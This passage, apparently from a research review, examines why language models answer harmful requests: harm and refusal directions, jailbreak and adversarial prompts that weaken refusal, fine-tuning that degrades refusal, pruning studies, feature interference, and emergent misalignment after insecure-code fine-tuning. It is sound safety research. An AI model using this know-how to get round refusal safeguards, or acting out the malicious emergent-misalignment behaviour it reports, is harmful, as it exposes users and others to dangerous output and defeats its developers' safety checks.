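The low cosine is also less informative than it looks, because it depends on how researchers construct the directions and which layer they examine. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine of 0.98 between harm and refusal directions built from overlapping sets of prompts at the end of the instruction, but 0.16 when the refusal direction came from further downstream. Chua and colleagues found the two directions close together in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B but not in the late ones.

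Zhao and colleagues next looked at adversarial prompts that had produced harmful answers, and scored each prompt by how close it was to each reference cluster. The refusal scores were negative overall, but the harm scores stayed high for some kinds of prompt. For those kinds, $r$ in the formula had dropped and $s$ had not, as this view predicts. For the other kinds, the harm score was also low, so a broken link between recognising harm and refusing cannot be the whole explanation.

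Zhao and colleagues also turned the harm reading into a safeguard called Latent Guard, which flags a request if the activation at the end of the instruction is closer to the harmful cluster than to the harmless one. They report that it matched or beat Llama Guard 3 8B, a later version of Meta's safety classifier, in many comparisons. On one class of adversarial prompts for Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time and Llama Guard 3 was right 17.8%. However, these comparisons used prompts that the model had already answered, so its own refusal had caught none of them. The comparisons show that the harm reading and refusal fail on different prompts, but not that the harm reading fails less often overall.

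### Training that weakens refusal but not the harm signal

Further training can also weaken a model's refusals while largely preserving its internal representation of harm. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that this representation barely changed. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the same pattern after training on harmless data, which can weaken refusal as a side effect.

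That study covered 120 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. In all eight, activations at the last template token fully separated the versions with weakened refusal from the rest. Zhao and colleagues saw activations group by behaviour at the same token. The result did not depend on which of two language models judged whether each answer complied with the harmful request, and the two agreed about 99% of the time.

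Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it could reduce $\gamma$ for every request. But when a model refuses one prompt and answers another, it uses the same weights for both, so something in the second prompt must weaken the link or counteract refusal.

Reblitz-Richardson offers a reason why the link between recognising harm and refusing might be fragile. Reblitz-Richardson used OLMo-3-7B, whose developer released versions from many stages of training, to track a small group of directions that separate morally loaded text from neutral text. These directions had settled by the end of pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of general text. Fine-tuning then rotated them once, by about 40 degrees, and later training did not rotate them further.

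The refusal direction was mostly new. Its cosine similarity with the closest equivalent in the pretrained model was 0.155, which is low, though higher than the 0.07 that a matched random direction would rarely exceed. Safety training therefore had to connect existing representations to a mostly new refusal mechanism, and it may have connected only some of those representations.

### How much of the moral content reaches refusal

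To measure what OLMo-3's refusal responds to, Reblitz-Richardson patched activations between 42 pairs of matched requests, such as one asking how to embezzle from an employer and one asking how to keep honest records of the employer's funds. The patches went into the attention heads that write to the token just before the reply. Some patches carried the whole difference between the two requests. Others carried only the part that lay along the top $k$ moral directions. For a signal such as refusal, the transfer is the share of the full patch's effect that the restricted patch reproduces:

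$$R(k) = \frac{\text{effect of patching only } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{effect of the full patch}}$$

The same patches gave a transfer for refusal and another for moral judgement, which is whether the model is about to approve or disapprove.

| Moral directions in the patch | Transfer to moral judgement | Transfer to refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
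| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Patching in more moral directions kept changing the model's judgement but had no further effect on refusal after the first three. Patching the harm direction alone gave a transfer to refusal of 0.33, slightly more than patching all 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3's refusal responds to a narrow harm signal and is unaffected by most of the moral content that affects its judgement.

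This supports a modified version of the view. The harm direction does affect refusal in OLMo-3, but refusal does not respond to the broader moral content. The model could therefore represent a request as wrong and still answer it, if the request is wrong in a way that the harm direction doesn't capture. Even the harm direction accounts for only a third of the full effect. About 76% of what drives refusal lies outside the 16 moral directions, and the study does not identify most of that 76%.

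The gap between judgement and refusal is also uncertain, since its 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.39 and so includes zero. The case for a real difference depends more on the refusal curve, which stayed flat in both batches that make up the 42 pairs. OLMo-3 also seldom refuses. On a scale of requests that ran from help with a monthly budget to help with money laundering, it refused only about 17% at the most harmful level.

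In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, refusal used as much of the moral content as judgement did. At layer 12, the transfer from the moral directions was 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for judgement. The harm direction alone reached 0.59. Qwen2.5-7B was in between, with a transfer to refusal of 0.54 from 16 moral directions and 0.38 from the harm direction. With only 19 pairs, Reblitz-Richardson could not tell whether Qwen's refusal and judgement really differ.

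### How strongly harm drives refusal

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured something close to $\gamma$. They searched Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for autoencoder features that influence refusal, separately for seven categories of harmful request. They treated the features found in every category (seven in Gemma and ten in Llama) as refusal features, and the rest, which were specific to certain categories, as harm features for subjects such as violence or drugs.

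Suppressing the harm features lowered the refusal features at the template tokens near the end of the prompt by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a hundred times as many random features lowered them by 5% and 19%. Harm features therefore drive refusal features in ordinary harmful requests, so the model uses the harm signal that probes detect.

The labelling of features as harm or refusal features is less certain than the effect. Yeo and colleagues sorted features by how many categories share them rather than by what they mean, so a general feature for danger would count as a refusal feature. They also searched only features whose directions are close to the refusal direction, which may have excluded some harm features.

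The same study took requests that the models refused when worded plainly but answered when worded adversarially, and compared the two versions. In Llama, the refusal features were 40% weaker in the adversarial version and the harm features only 10% weaker. In Gemma, the refusal features were 73% weaker and the harm features 49% weaker.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the loss of harm signal contributed to the fall in refusal. Suppressing the harm features cut Llama's refusal features by about half. If the effect is proportional, a 10% loss of harm signal should cut them by about 5%, compared with the 40% observed. For Gemma, the same calculation predicts a 24% cut, compared with the 73% observed. Most of the fall in both models would then come from something other than weaker harm features, which corresponds to a lower $\gamma$ or a negative $\beta$. The estimate is crude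 because the effect may not be proportional and the two experiments did not use identical sets of harm features. Still, it suggests that the link between harm and refusal features matters even in Gemma, where the harm signal also weakens.

### Raising recognition in ambiguous prompts

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, strengthened the harm signal instead. They separated a "recognition axis", meant to represent harmful content, from an "execution axis", meant to produce refusals. In three models, the two axes were nearly opposite in the early layers, with a cosine of about −0.9, and nearly unrelated in the late layers.

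The way Wu and colleagues built the axes could explain much of the opposition between them in the early layers. Let $A$ be the difference between harmful and harmless activations in the normal model, and $B$ the same difference with the main refusal heads switched off. The recognition axis approximates $B$, and the execution axis approximates $A - B$. Because the execution axis subtracts $B$, the two axes can look opposed even if $A$ and $B$ are unrelated. For example, if $A$ and $B$ were equally long and at right angles, the cosine between the axes would be −0.71. The separation in the deep layers does not follow from the construction in this way.

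The steering experiment is more informative. Wu and colleagues wrote 100 prompts with a possible double meaning, half asking for a story and half for instructions. They added the recognition axis and counted how often the model's response took the harmful meaning.

| Model | Responses that took the harmful meaning | Share of those that were refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 93.2% |
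| Qwen2.5-7B | 96% | 93.8% |

In Mistral and Qwen, strengthening the harm signal nearly always led to refusal, as the weak-meaning view would predict. Llama usually continued with a darker text and a warning, which Wu and colleagues describe as recognition without action. But many of these texts gave the model no reason to refuse, such as a comic story about a beagle that turned into one about a snarling beast. The results for Llama would be stronger evidence if they covered only requests for instructions, where a harmful reading does call for a refusal.

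Wu and colleagues also added the execution axis to harmless prompts, which reliably triggered refusal only in Llama. Llama refused 96% of the prompts in one set and 64% in another. Mistral refused 42% and 6%, and Qwen 18% and 28%.

Studies of Llama-3.1-8B give conflicting evidence about how closely harm and refusal are linked. The steering by Wu and colleagues suggests a weak link, but the patching by Reblitz-Richardson and the feature suppression by Yeo and colleagues suggest a strong one. The patching deserves more weight than the steering because it uses model states from real requests. The harm direction also failed to shift Llama's judgement in Reblitz-Richardson's controlled test. A single added direction may therefore capture Llama's representation of harm poorly. If so, its failure to trigger refusal is weak evidence about the link.

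### Attention heads that keep responding

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within each layer, that stay active when refusal fails. For each head in the lower layers of Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B, they measured how much it added to the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. They compared benign requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and adversarial versions of those harmful requests that it answered. About 10,000 adversarial prompts yielded only 176 usable pairs for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2.

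In Llama-3, 80 of the 416 heads distinguished harmful from benign requests and responded similarly to the plain and adversarial versions. Another 21 contributed less to refusal in the adversarial version, and 17 contributed more. Llama-2 showed a similar division. Suppressing the heads that contributed more reduced activity in the middle layers by 14% in Llama-3 and 18% in Llama-2. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports a related pattern in Llama-2, where the heads most important for safety had much less influence on adversarial prompts than on plain harmful ones.

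Yin and colleagues conclude that adversarial prompts bypass the harm signal and do not erase it. Some of their own results make this less clear:

- The signal survived in a weaker form. Average activity in the middle layers was 72% of its level for plain harmful requests in Llama-3, and 56% in Llama-2.
- This average ignores signs, so a head that pushes away from refusal counts as much as one that pushes toward it.
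- The heads that contributed more did so mainly because of the added adversarial wording. On the words of the harmful request itself, they responded about as much as the heads that contributed less.
- All the measurements are along the refusal direction. A partly surviving refusal signal is also what one would expect if the signal simply fell short of its threshold.

The study is good evidence that refusal fails unevenly, with some components staying active while others do not, but weaker evidence that the model still recognises the harm in the request.

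### Separate machinery for answering and refusing

The studies so far compare recognition with refusal. A harmful answer also requires the model to write the harmful content, and Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, asked whether that ability depends on different weights. They used pruning, which sets chosen weights to zero. To choose them, they scored every weight $W_{ij}$ on a set of harmful responses:

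$$I(W_{ij}) = W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's loss on a harmful response, which is high when the response is unlikely. A negative score means removing the weight should make the response less likely. Orgad and colleagues removed the weights with the strongest negative scores, but kept any that were also important for ordinary tasks. The removed weights made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion.

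They then tested the pruned models on harmful requests, on yes-or-no questions about whether a request is harmful, and on requests to explain why something is harmful. They ran these tests in a setting that kept the models from refusing, so that they could measure these abilities separately from refusal.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B, before | Llama-3.1-8B, after | Qwen2.5-14B, before | Qwen2.5-14B, after |
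|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests classed as harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Benign requests classed as harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

After pruning, harmful answers almost disappeared, but the models could still identify harmful requests and explain the danger. The pruned Llama distinguished harmful from benign requests somewhat less well than before, classing about a third of benign requests as harmful. In normal use, both pruned models refused nearly every request for an explanation, so their remaining abilities were hard to see.

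Weights that Orgad and colleagues found using one type of harm, such as malware, also mattered for others, such as hate speech. By contrast, the sets of weights for generating, refusing, explaining and detecting harm hardly overlapped, and any two sets shared less than 3.3% of their combined weights. Impairing either refusal or harmful generation left the models able to do the other.

Detection was harder to isolate. In Qwen2.5-14B, pruning the detection weights made the model answer "No" to almost every question about harm, yet it still refused 81% of harmful requests. This could be refusal without recognition, but the model also answered "No" for every benign request, so it may just have lost the ability to answer "Yes". In Llama-3.1-8B, no amount of pruning removed detection without damaging the model's general use of language, so recognition there seems to depend on the same weights as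 ordinary comprehension.

Orgad and colleagues also tested where in the network each mechanism sits. They pruned the refusal weights or the harmful-generation weights within a single run of consecutive layers and compared the effect with pruning them throughout the model. For refusal, pruning within five to seven layers, or 11 to 16% of each model, reproduced the full effect. For harmful generation, the shortest run that did so in Llama covered half the model, and in two Qwen models even half was not enough. Refusal works like a gate at one stage of the computation, while the ability to write harmful answers is spread over much of the network.

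Such a gate can fail while everything behind it keeps working. This is the strongest structural evidence that the link between recognising harm and refusing can break. The same result supports the weak-meaning view, which assumes that a model needs less of the harmful meaning to answer than to refuse. If answering and refusing use different weights, they can easily need different amounts of it.

Pruning does not show which of these failures happens when an unaltered model answers a harmful request. Orgad and colleagues note that their method identifies weights that a behaviour needs, but not the whole mechanism behind it. Harmful generation and refusal are also not completely separate. Pruning the harmful-generation weights raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests for financial advice from 2% to 70%, so some of those weights normally suppress refusal.

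The separation appears to come from safety training. Orgad and colleagues compared versions of OLMo-3 from successive training stages while keeping each one from refusing. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, pruning could reduce harmfulness by only 38.5% before it damaged factual recall too much. After the next stage, which trains the model to prefer better answers over worse ones, pruning could reduce harmfulness by 94.1%.

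### Whether a high reading means that the model recognised the harm

Much of the case for this view depends on harm-probe scores that stay high when a model answers a harmful request. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), for example, harmful requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered under adversarial conditions scored 0.975 on a harm probe, while those it refused scored 0.966 and benign requests scored 0.055. The adversarial conditions did not change the wording of the requests, so a high score is less surprising here than it would be for an ambiguous request.

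The probe also depended heavily on phrasing. It averaged 0.97 on harmful prompts worded like its training examples and 0.49 on those worded differently. Training it on more varied examples raised its false alarm rate on harmless prompts that sound dangerous from 12% to 64%. The probe had partly learned how harmful requests tend to be worded.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) raises the most serious objection. It tested 38 ways of reading harm across 15 open models. A harm reading can mix a judgement about the request with how the model is going to reply, so the study selected the readings that were independent of the model's decision. A simple classifier trained on the same examples did as well as these readings, even though it saw only a numerical summary of the text from a sentence-embedding model. At the same false-alarm rate, the readings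 caught no more reworded harmful prompts than the model's own refusals did.

This seems to conflict with the results of Yin and colleagues, who built a detector from the activations that best separate harmful from benign requests. They scored it with F1, which penalises both missed harmful requests and false alarms. Averaged over ten datasets, the detector scored 0.853 for Gemma-2B, compared with 0.470 for the model's own refusals. For Llama-3-8B the gap was smaller, 0.888 against 0.797. But a model's refusals have a fixed false-alarm rate, while the detector's threshold is adjustable, so some of its advantage could come from accepting more false alarms to reduce misses. The comparison at equal false-alarm rates rules out this explanation, so it is a better test of whether the activations contain a harm judgement that refusal fails to use.

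The objection weakens the inference from a high harm reading to the conclusion that the model recognised the harm and answered anyway. If a classifier that sees only the text does just as well, a high reading may show little more than that the request uses language typical of harmful requests. Ambiguous requests are the hardest case for such a reading, because their words may look harmless and only the context makes the meaning harmful. The objection does not undo the evidence that harm and refusal are separate, or that harm features normally drive refusal features.

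## The view that overlapping features distort the safety signal

On this view, a harmful meaning can be present at full strength and still give a low harm reading if other features in the same activation lower the reading. This interference comes from superposition in the strict sense, where the harm direction overlaps with the directions of unrelated features. Each active unrelated feature adds interference equal to its strength times its overlap with the harm direction.

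Suppose the harm feature has a strength of 1 and the refusal threshold is 0.65. An unrelated feature, such as a style of writing, is active with a strength of 1.5, and its direction has an overlap of −0.3 with the harm direction. The harm reading is then

$$1 + 1.5 \times (-0.3) = 0.55$$

The model does not refuse a request that it would have refused without the unrelated feature. It can still use the harmful meaning in its answer if the layers that produce the answer depend on other directions in the activation. This is plausible because Orgad and colleagues found that answering and refusing depend on mostly different weights.

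A harm feature with a strength of 0.55 and no interference would give the same reading. A plain projection therefore can't distinguish this view from the weak-meaning view, although the two differ over how much harmful meaning the activation contains.

### Correcting a reading for overlap

A reader is the direction that a probe or a later layer uses to measure a feature. The plain reader for harm is the harm direction itself, $w_h$. If the unrelated direction $w_u$ is known, a corrected reader $r$ can ignore it. It has to give 1 for the harm direction and 0 for the unrelated one:

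$$r = \frac{w_h + 0.3\,w_u}{1 - 0.09}, \qquad r^{\top}w_h = 1, \qquad r^{\top}w_u = 0$$

This reader restores the harm reading to 1, however strong the unrelated feature is. But $r$ is longer than the plain reader, so it amplifies any random noise in the activation. The amplification factor is the length of $r$, which is $1/\sqrt{1-0.09}$, or 1.05. At an overlap of −0.95, the factor is 3.2.

The table shows the consequences if noise shifts the plain reading by a typical amount of 0.1.

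| Overlap | Plain reading | Corrected reading | Noise factor | Refusals missed with the corrected reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.02% |
| −0.3 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.04% |
| −0.7 | −0.05 | 1 | 1.40 | 0.6% |
| −0.95 | −0.43 | 1 | 3.20 | 14% |

A researcher who trains a probe may get something close to the corrected reader, while the model's refusal still depends on the plain one. The probe would then output 1 on a request that the model answered, and the researcher would conclude that the model recognised the harm but failed to act on it. Interference can therefore look like a broken link between harm and refusal. In the formula $r = \gamma s + \beta$ from the discussion of that view, where $r$ is the refusal signal, the interference is a negative $\beta$.

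### From toy networks to image classifiers

Most of the evidence that interference can make a network fail comes from research on adversarial examples. These are inputs with a small change that leaves the right answer the same but is chosen to make the network get it wrong. Most of this research is on images, where a person may not be able to see the change.

Elhage and colleagues connected adversarial examples to superposition in 2022. In their toy networks, small changes spread across many overlapping features could add up to a large error. They limited each change to a tenth of the average input's size and measured the most damage it could do. As superposition formed, vulnerability to these changes more than tripled, and it closely followed the number of features stored per dimension. Training the networks to withstand such changes reduced superposition, but removing it completely required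 training against changes 80% as large as the input.

They hesitated to extend the result to real networks because adversarial examples already had good explanations that do not involve superposition. For instance, networks behave almost linearly, so many tiny changes to an image with thousands of pixels can add up even if no features overlap. Networks may also rely on patterns that predict the right answer but are easy to disturb.

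Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the connection between superposition and vulnerability to adversarial examples in both directions. They trained 30 toy networks to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, varying how rare the features were. Networks that stored more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable. Training the networks to be robust lowered both their vulnerability and the number of features they stored per dimension. In the robust network they examined most closely, the average overlap between features was about half that of its ordinary counterpart.

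Gorton and Lewis suspect that vulnerability depends on how the overlaps are arranged as well as on the total amount of superposition. Vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs, an arrangement in which each feature interferes with only one other. Robust networks were also often less vulnerable than their level of superposition would predict.

Gorton and Lewis also tested a real network, the image classifier ResNet18. Nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition in such a network, so they could only compare ordinary versions with versions trained to be robust. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the robust versions' activations more accurately with the same number of active features. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other hypothesis for it. Another hypothesis is that robust training makes activations vary along fewer dimensions,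 which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not their features overlap.

In the same study, adversarial images activated more autoencoder features than ordinary images did. In the last stage of the ordinary network, ordinary images activated 126 features on average, compared with 128 for the weaker of two kinds of adversarial image and 351 for the stronger. This fits the idea that adversarial changes work through many interfering features, but it could also be a side effect of using an autoencoder on images unlike those it was trained on.

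In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) predicted that if interference causes the errors, the overlaps between features should determine which small changes to an input do the most damage. They tested this on networks that had to pick the class with the most evidence after compressing the evidence into fewer dimensions than there were classes. Because the right answer could always be computed, they counted a change as adversarial only if it made the network wrong. The cosine similarity between the predicted and actual most damaging changes was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with zero for random changes.

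When the networks had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempts produced an adversarial example. With two dimensions, accuracy under adversarial changes was 98.7% for two classes and 11.1% for eight. A network with five dimensions and the same ratio of four classes per dimension reached 33.5%, so the ratio alone did not determine accuracy.

The same study explains why an adversarial example for one network sometimes fools another. Networks trained on uncorrelated data arranged their features differently each time, and only 5% of adversarial examples carried over between them. When correlations in the data made the networks arrange their features in nearly the same way, 98% carried over.

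The results for image classifiers are less clear. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the final classification in networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. They then compared the overlaps between classes with the side effects of adversarial changes on classes other than the right answer and the wrong one chosen. The correlation was 0.89 with a two-dimensional layer but only 0.16 with a ten-dimensional one.

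| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on adversarial images | Correlation between overlaps and side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

The networks did almost equally badly on adversarial images at every width. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images did improve with width, so Stevinson and colleagues argue that the vulnerability does not come from a general loss of capacity. But the adversarial result also means that overlap between the classes cannot be the main reason the widest network is vulnerable. Overlaps in earlier layers might contribute, but this experiment did not measure them. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to create vulnerability but not necessary for it.

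None of these experiments involved a language model or a refusal. They also measured the worst case, in which someone can slightly adjust every number in the input to do as much damage as possible. A person who writes an ambiguous request can change only words and usually isn't searching for the most damaging combination.

### Three diagnoses for a reading that drifts

Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference*, apply the same mathematics to refusal. They start from pairs of prompts that deserve the same treatment, such as a harmful request and its translation, which a model may refuse in one language and answer in another. Let $u$ be the reader that the safeguard uses, $w_j$ the direction of feature $j$, and $z_j$ and $z'_j$ the strengths of that feature in the two prompts. The difference between the two readings, which they call drift, is

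$$u^{\top}h - u^{\top}h' = \sum_j (u^{\top}w_j)(z_j - z'_j)$$

A feature contributes to drift only if its strength differs between the prompts and its direction overlaps with the reader. If the harmful meaning is weaker in one version, that difference appears in the term for the harm feature, and all the other terms are interference.

They next ask how sensitive a reader is to a chosen set $B$ of features that should not matter, such as those that mark the language of the text. They call this the reader's exposure:

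$$\rho = \sqrt{\sum_{j\in B}(u^{\top}w_j)^2}$$

The exposure is the largest drift in the safety reading that a change of total size one in the overlapping features can cause. In the worked example, the only such feature has an overlap of −0.3, so the exposure is 0.3, and a change of 1.5 in that feature shifts the reading by 0.45.

High exposure may be the fault of one reader or of the activations themselves. To find out which, Ahnouch and Elaachak calculate the lowest exposure $\chi$ that any linear reader could have while still giving 1 for the harm direction. This leads to three diagnoses:

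- **A faulty reader.** The exposure is high, but another reader could ignore the unrelated features at little cost. The example with an overlap of −0.3 belongs here.
- **A fix too noisy to use.** A reader that ignores the unrelated features exists, but it amplifies noise too much. If $\phi$ is the angle between the harm direction and the space that the unrelated directions span, the noise factor is $1/\sin\phi$. With one unrelated feature, this is the same factor as before, so an overlap of −0.95 gives 3.2.
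- **A collision.** The harm direction is itself a combination of unrelated directions, so any linear reader that ignores all of them also ignores harm.

In the earlier superposition example, the three directions at 120 degrees to one another in a plane form a collision. If one of them represents harm, it equals minus the sum of the other two, so a linear reader that gives 0 for those two must also give 0 for harm. The plain reader's exposure is 0.71, and no other linear reader can do better. But a non-linear decoder can often still recover the harm feature, and a transformer's layers are not linear, so a collision does not prove that the model has lost the information.

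Ahnouch and Elaachak simulated each of the three cases to show that behaviour alone cannot distinguish them. They gave all three the same exposure and the same scores from the original reader. They then looked for the best replacement that lost at most one percentage point of accuracy.

| Diagnosis | Exposure of the original reader | Lowest possible exposure | Noise factor of the exact fix | Drift before | Drift after |
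|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty reader | 0.88 | 0 | 1.35 | 0.518 | 0.150 |
| Fix too noisy to use | 0.88 | 0 | 91.59 | 0.518 | 0.453 |
| Collision | 0.88 | 0.88 | No exact fix | 0.518 | 0.519 |

The exact fix classified 99.99% of the test cases correctly in the first simulation but only 52.16% in the second, which is barely better than guessing. In both simulations, harm had an overlap of only 0.22 with each unrelated feature. Sixteen such features together produced the exposure of 0.88, so a safeguard can be badly exposed even when each overlap is small.

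The diagnosis depends on which features go into the set $B$. The feature directions in a layer that stores a million features in 4,096 dimensions almost certainly span the whole space, so if all the features may vary, harm is always in a collision. It is more useful to limit $B$ to the much smaller set of features that vary between the prompts at issue.

### The amount of superposition is a poor guide

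Crowding alone does not determine how safe a layer is. In another simulation, Ahnouch and Elaachak kept the crowding constant, at 192 features in 64 dimensions, and changed only how the unrelated features lay relative to harm. They counted how often a harmful request was refused in one version but not in the other. This never happened when the unrelated directions were perpendicular to harm. It happened in 1.5% of cases with random directions, and in 30.7% when every unrelated feature had an overlap of 0.5 with harm.

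They also trained 24 toy networks to store up to 80 features in 20 dimensions, and analysed the 19 that stored enough of them. When all features were equally important, the number of features per dimension explained 82% of the variation in vulnerability to adversarial changes, much as in the earlier toy experiments. When they pooled these networks with others in which some features mattered more than others, this ratio explained only 11%. Training had protected the most important feature, which typically had about a quarter as much interference as a feature of middling importance.

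This weakens the case for interference in refusal. Companies put a lot of effort into training models to refuse, which may make harm an important feature in this sense. If language models behave like the toy networks, the harm direction would then be among those with the least interference. On the other hand, Reblitz-Richardson found that one model's refusal direction formed mostly after pretraining, and a direction added late has to fit in among features that already fill the space.

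Nearly all of these tests are synthetic. The exception, by Ahnouch and Elaachak, used a multilingual sentence encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector of 384 numbers. They scored 300 professionally translated sentences by how well each matched a fixed English query. The scoring direction had 0.979 of its length in the space of differences between translations, compared with about 0.76 for a random direction. An exact fix existed, with a noise factor of 4.9, but it made the drift worse on new sentences and produced scores barely related to the original ones. A partial correction reduced the drift by 7% for the languages used to build it and by 13% for three others. The second diagnosis therefore applied here, but the sentences were harmless and the encoder has no refusal behavior to measure.

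### Overlapping features in language models

The best evidence on overlaps in actual language models comes from *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025). They used sparse autoencoders to find pairs of features with unrelated descriptions but overlapping directions in two small models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. Strengthening one feature of a pair shifted the model's predictions toward the subject of the other, and larger overlaps produced larger shifts. The effect remained after they accounted for any similarity in meaning between the two features, so interference between seemingly unrelated features does affect a language model's predictions.

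The study examined 459,229 feature pairs that appeared in both models and had overlaps above 0.4, roughly ten times the typical overlap of random directions in models of this size. Two larger language models then judged whether each pair had a hidden connection, and at least one of them found a plausible connection in only 27.7% of the pairs. Gong and colleagues conclude that superposition in language models is not random. If that is right, different models may also share the same interfering features for harm.

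Some of these pairs may be less unrelated than they look. One pair links Beethoven with expressions of frustration. Both judges considered these unrelated, but Gong and colleagues suggest that texts about Beethoven's deafness might connect them. In a separate test, a language model had to choose the more closely related of two pairs with equally dissimilar descriptions. It chose the pair with more overlap 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the matches between the two models could also be coincidence, because the 32,768 features of a single autoencoder form more than 500 million possible pairs.

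The effects carried over unevenly to larger models. In Llama-3.1-70B, overlapping features from the small models brought place names into the 30 most likely next tokens 28.2% of the time, compared with 24.5% for random features. In Gemma-2-9B, the rates for scientific terms were essentially the same, at 20.4% and 20.2%. For several other subjects, the overlaps had no clear effect in the larger models.

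The study did not test refusal, and it sorted features by positive overlaps. A feature that overlaps positively with harm would raise the harm reading and make refusal more likely. An unrelated feature could explain a missed refusal only if its overlap with harm were negative.

### Emergent misalignment

Overlap could also affect safety during training. Emergent misalignment is bad behaviour that spreads from narrow fine-tuning. A model trained only to write insecure code, for example, may start giving malicious answers to questions that have nothing to do with programming. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, propose that fine-tuning strengthens one feature and, through overlap, its neighbours. If training moves the activation by an amount $\alpha$ along the direction $w_t$ of the feature it targets, the reading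 of another feature $j$ changes by

$$\Delta_j = \alpha\,(w_j^{\top}w_t)$$

With an overlap of 0.2, a harmful feature would get a fifth of the change meant for the target.

To test this, they fine-tuned five open models on secure or insecure code. They used sparse autoencoders to find the features most associated with each kind of code and with toxic text, and measured how close the code features were to the toxic ones. They then asked the fine-tuned models open questions such as "What is your wish?" and counted the misaligned answers, of which the original models had given none.

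| Model | Overlap of secure-code and toxic features | Overlap of insecure-code and toxic features | Misaligned answers after secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

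Insecure code was closer to toxic features than secure code was in every model, and it always led to more misaligned answers. Incorrect health, career and legal advice gave similar results in Gemma-2-2B. But the size of the overlap did not predict well how many answers were misaligned. Llama had the largest overlap but fewer than half as many misaligned answers as gpt-oss. In the smallest Gemma, secure code produced 56 misaligned answers despite an overlap of only 0.047.

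Minegishi and colleagues also used the overlaps between features to filter training data. From a mixture of secure and insecure code, they removed the half of the examples closest to toxic features, which cut the number of misaligned answers from 87 to 57. Removing half at random cut it only to 84. The geometric method did about as well as having a language model pick out the harmful examples, which left 59 misaligned answers.

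The researchers describe their evidence as mainly correlational, since they did not move the features apart and check whether the misalignment disappeared. It is also unclear whether the features are close because the model has too few dimensions. The researchers' own explanation is that insecure code and toxic language often occur together in online text. Two features can have similar directions because their meanings are related, even in a model with plenty of dimensions. In that case, the explanation of emergent misalignment would still be geometric but would not depend on superposition.

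By the same formula, fine-tuning on a harmless subject whose direction has a negative overlap with the refusal direction would weaken refusal, even if no training example concerned safety. Minegishi and colleagues did not test this.

### Whether ordinary prompts produce enough interference

An overlap of −0.3 is far too large to arise by chance in a layer with thousands of dimensions, so the worked example needs an explanation of why training would give an unrelated feature a negative overlap nearly that large with the harm feature.

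Some toy networks gave opposite directions to features that never occurred together. In ordinary text, dangerous instructions seldom appear in a children's story, so a language model might give the two partly opposed directions. A request that combined them would then get a lower harm reading than the dangerous instructions alone. By contrast, when Elhage and colleagues stored two groups of ten features in ten dimensions, with the features in each group always occurring together, the directions within each group were nearly perpendicular. Interference should therefore be small on familiar kinds of request and concentrated in unusual combinations. Stevinson and colleagues likewise expect it to stay manageable on natural inputs, where few features are active at once.

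A model may also learn to correct for interference. If a common feature often obscured the harm signal during safety training, training would push the refusal mechanism toward a reader that ignores that feature, much like $r$ in the worked example. Interference would remain mainly where the correction amplifies noise too much or where the combination of features was too rare in training for the model to learn a correction, which again suggests that it would mostly affect unusual requests.

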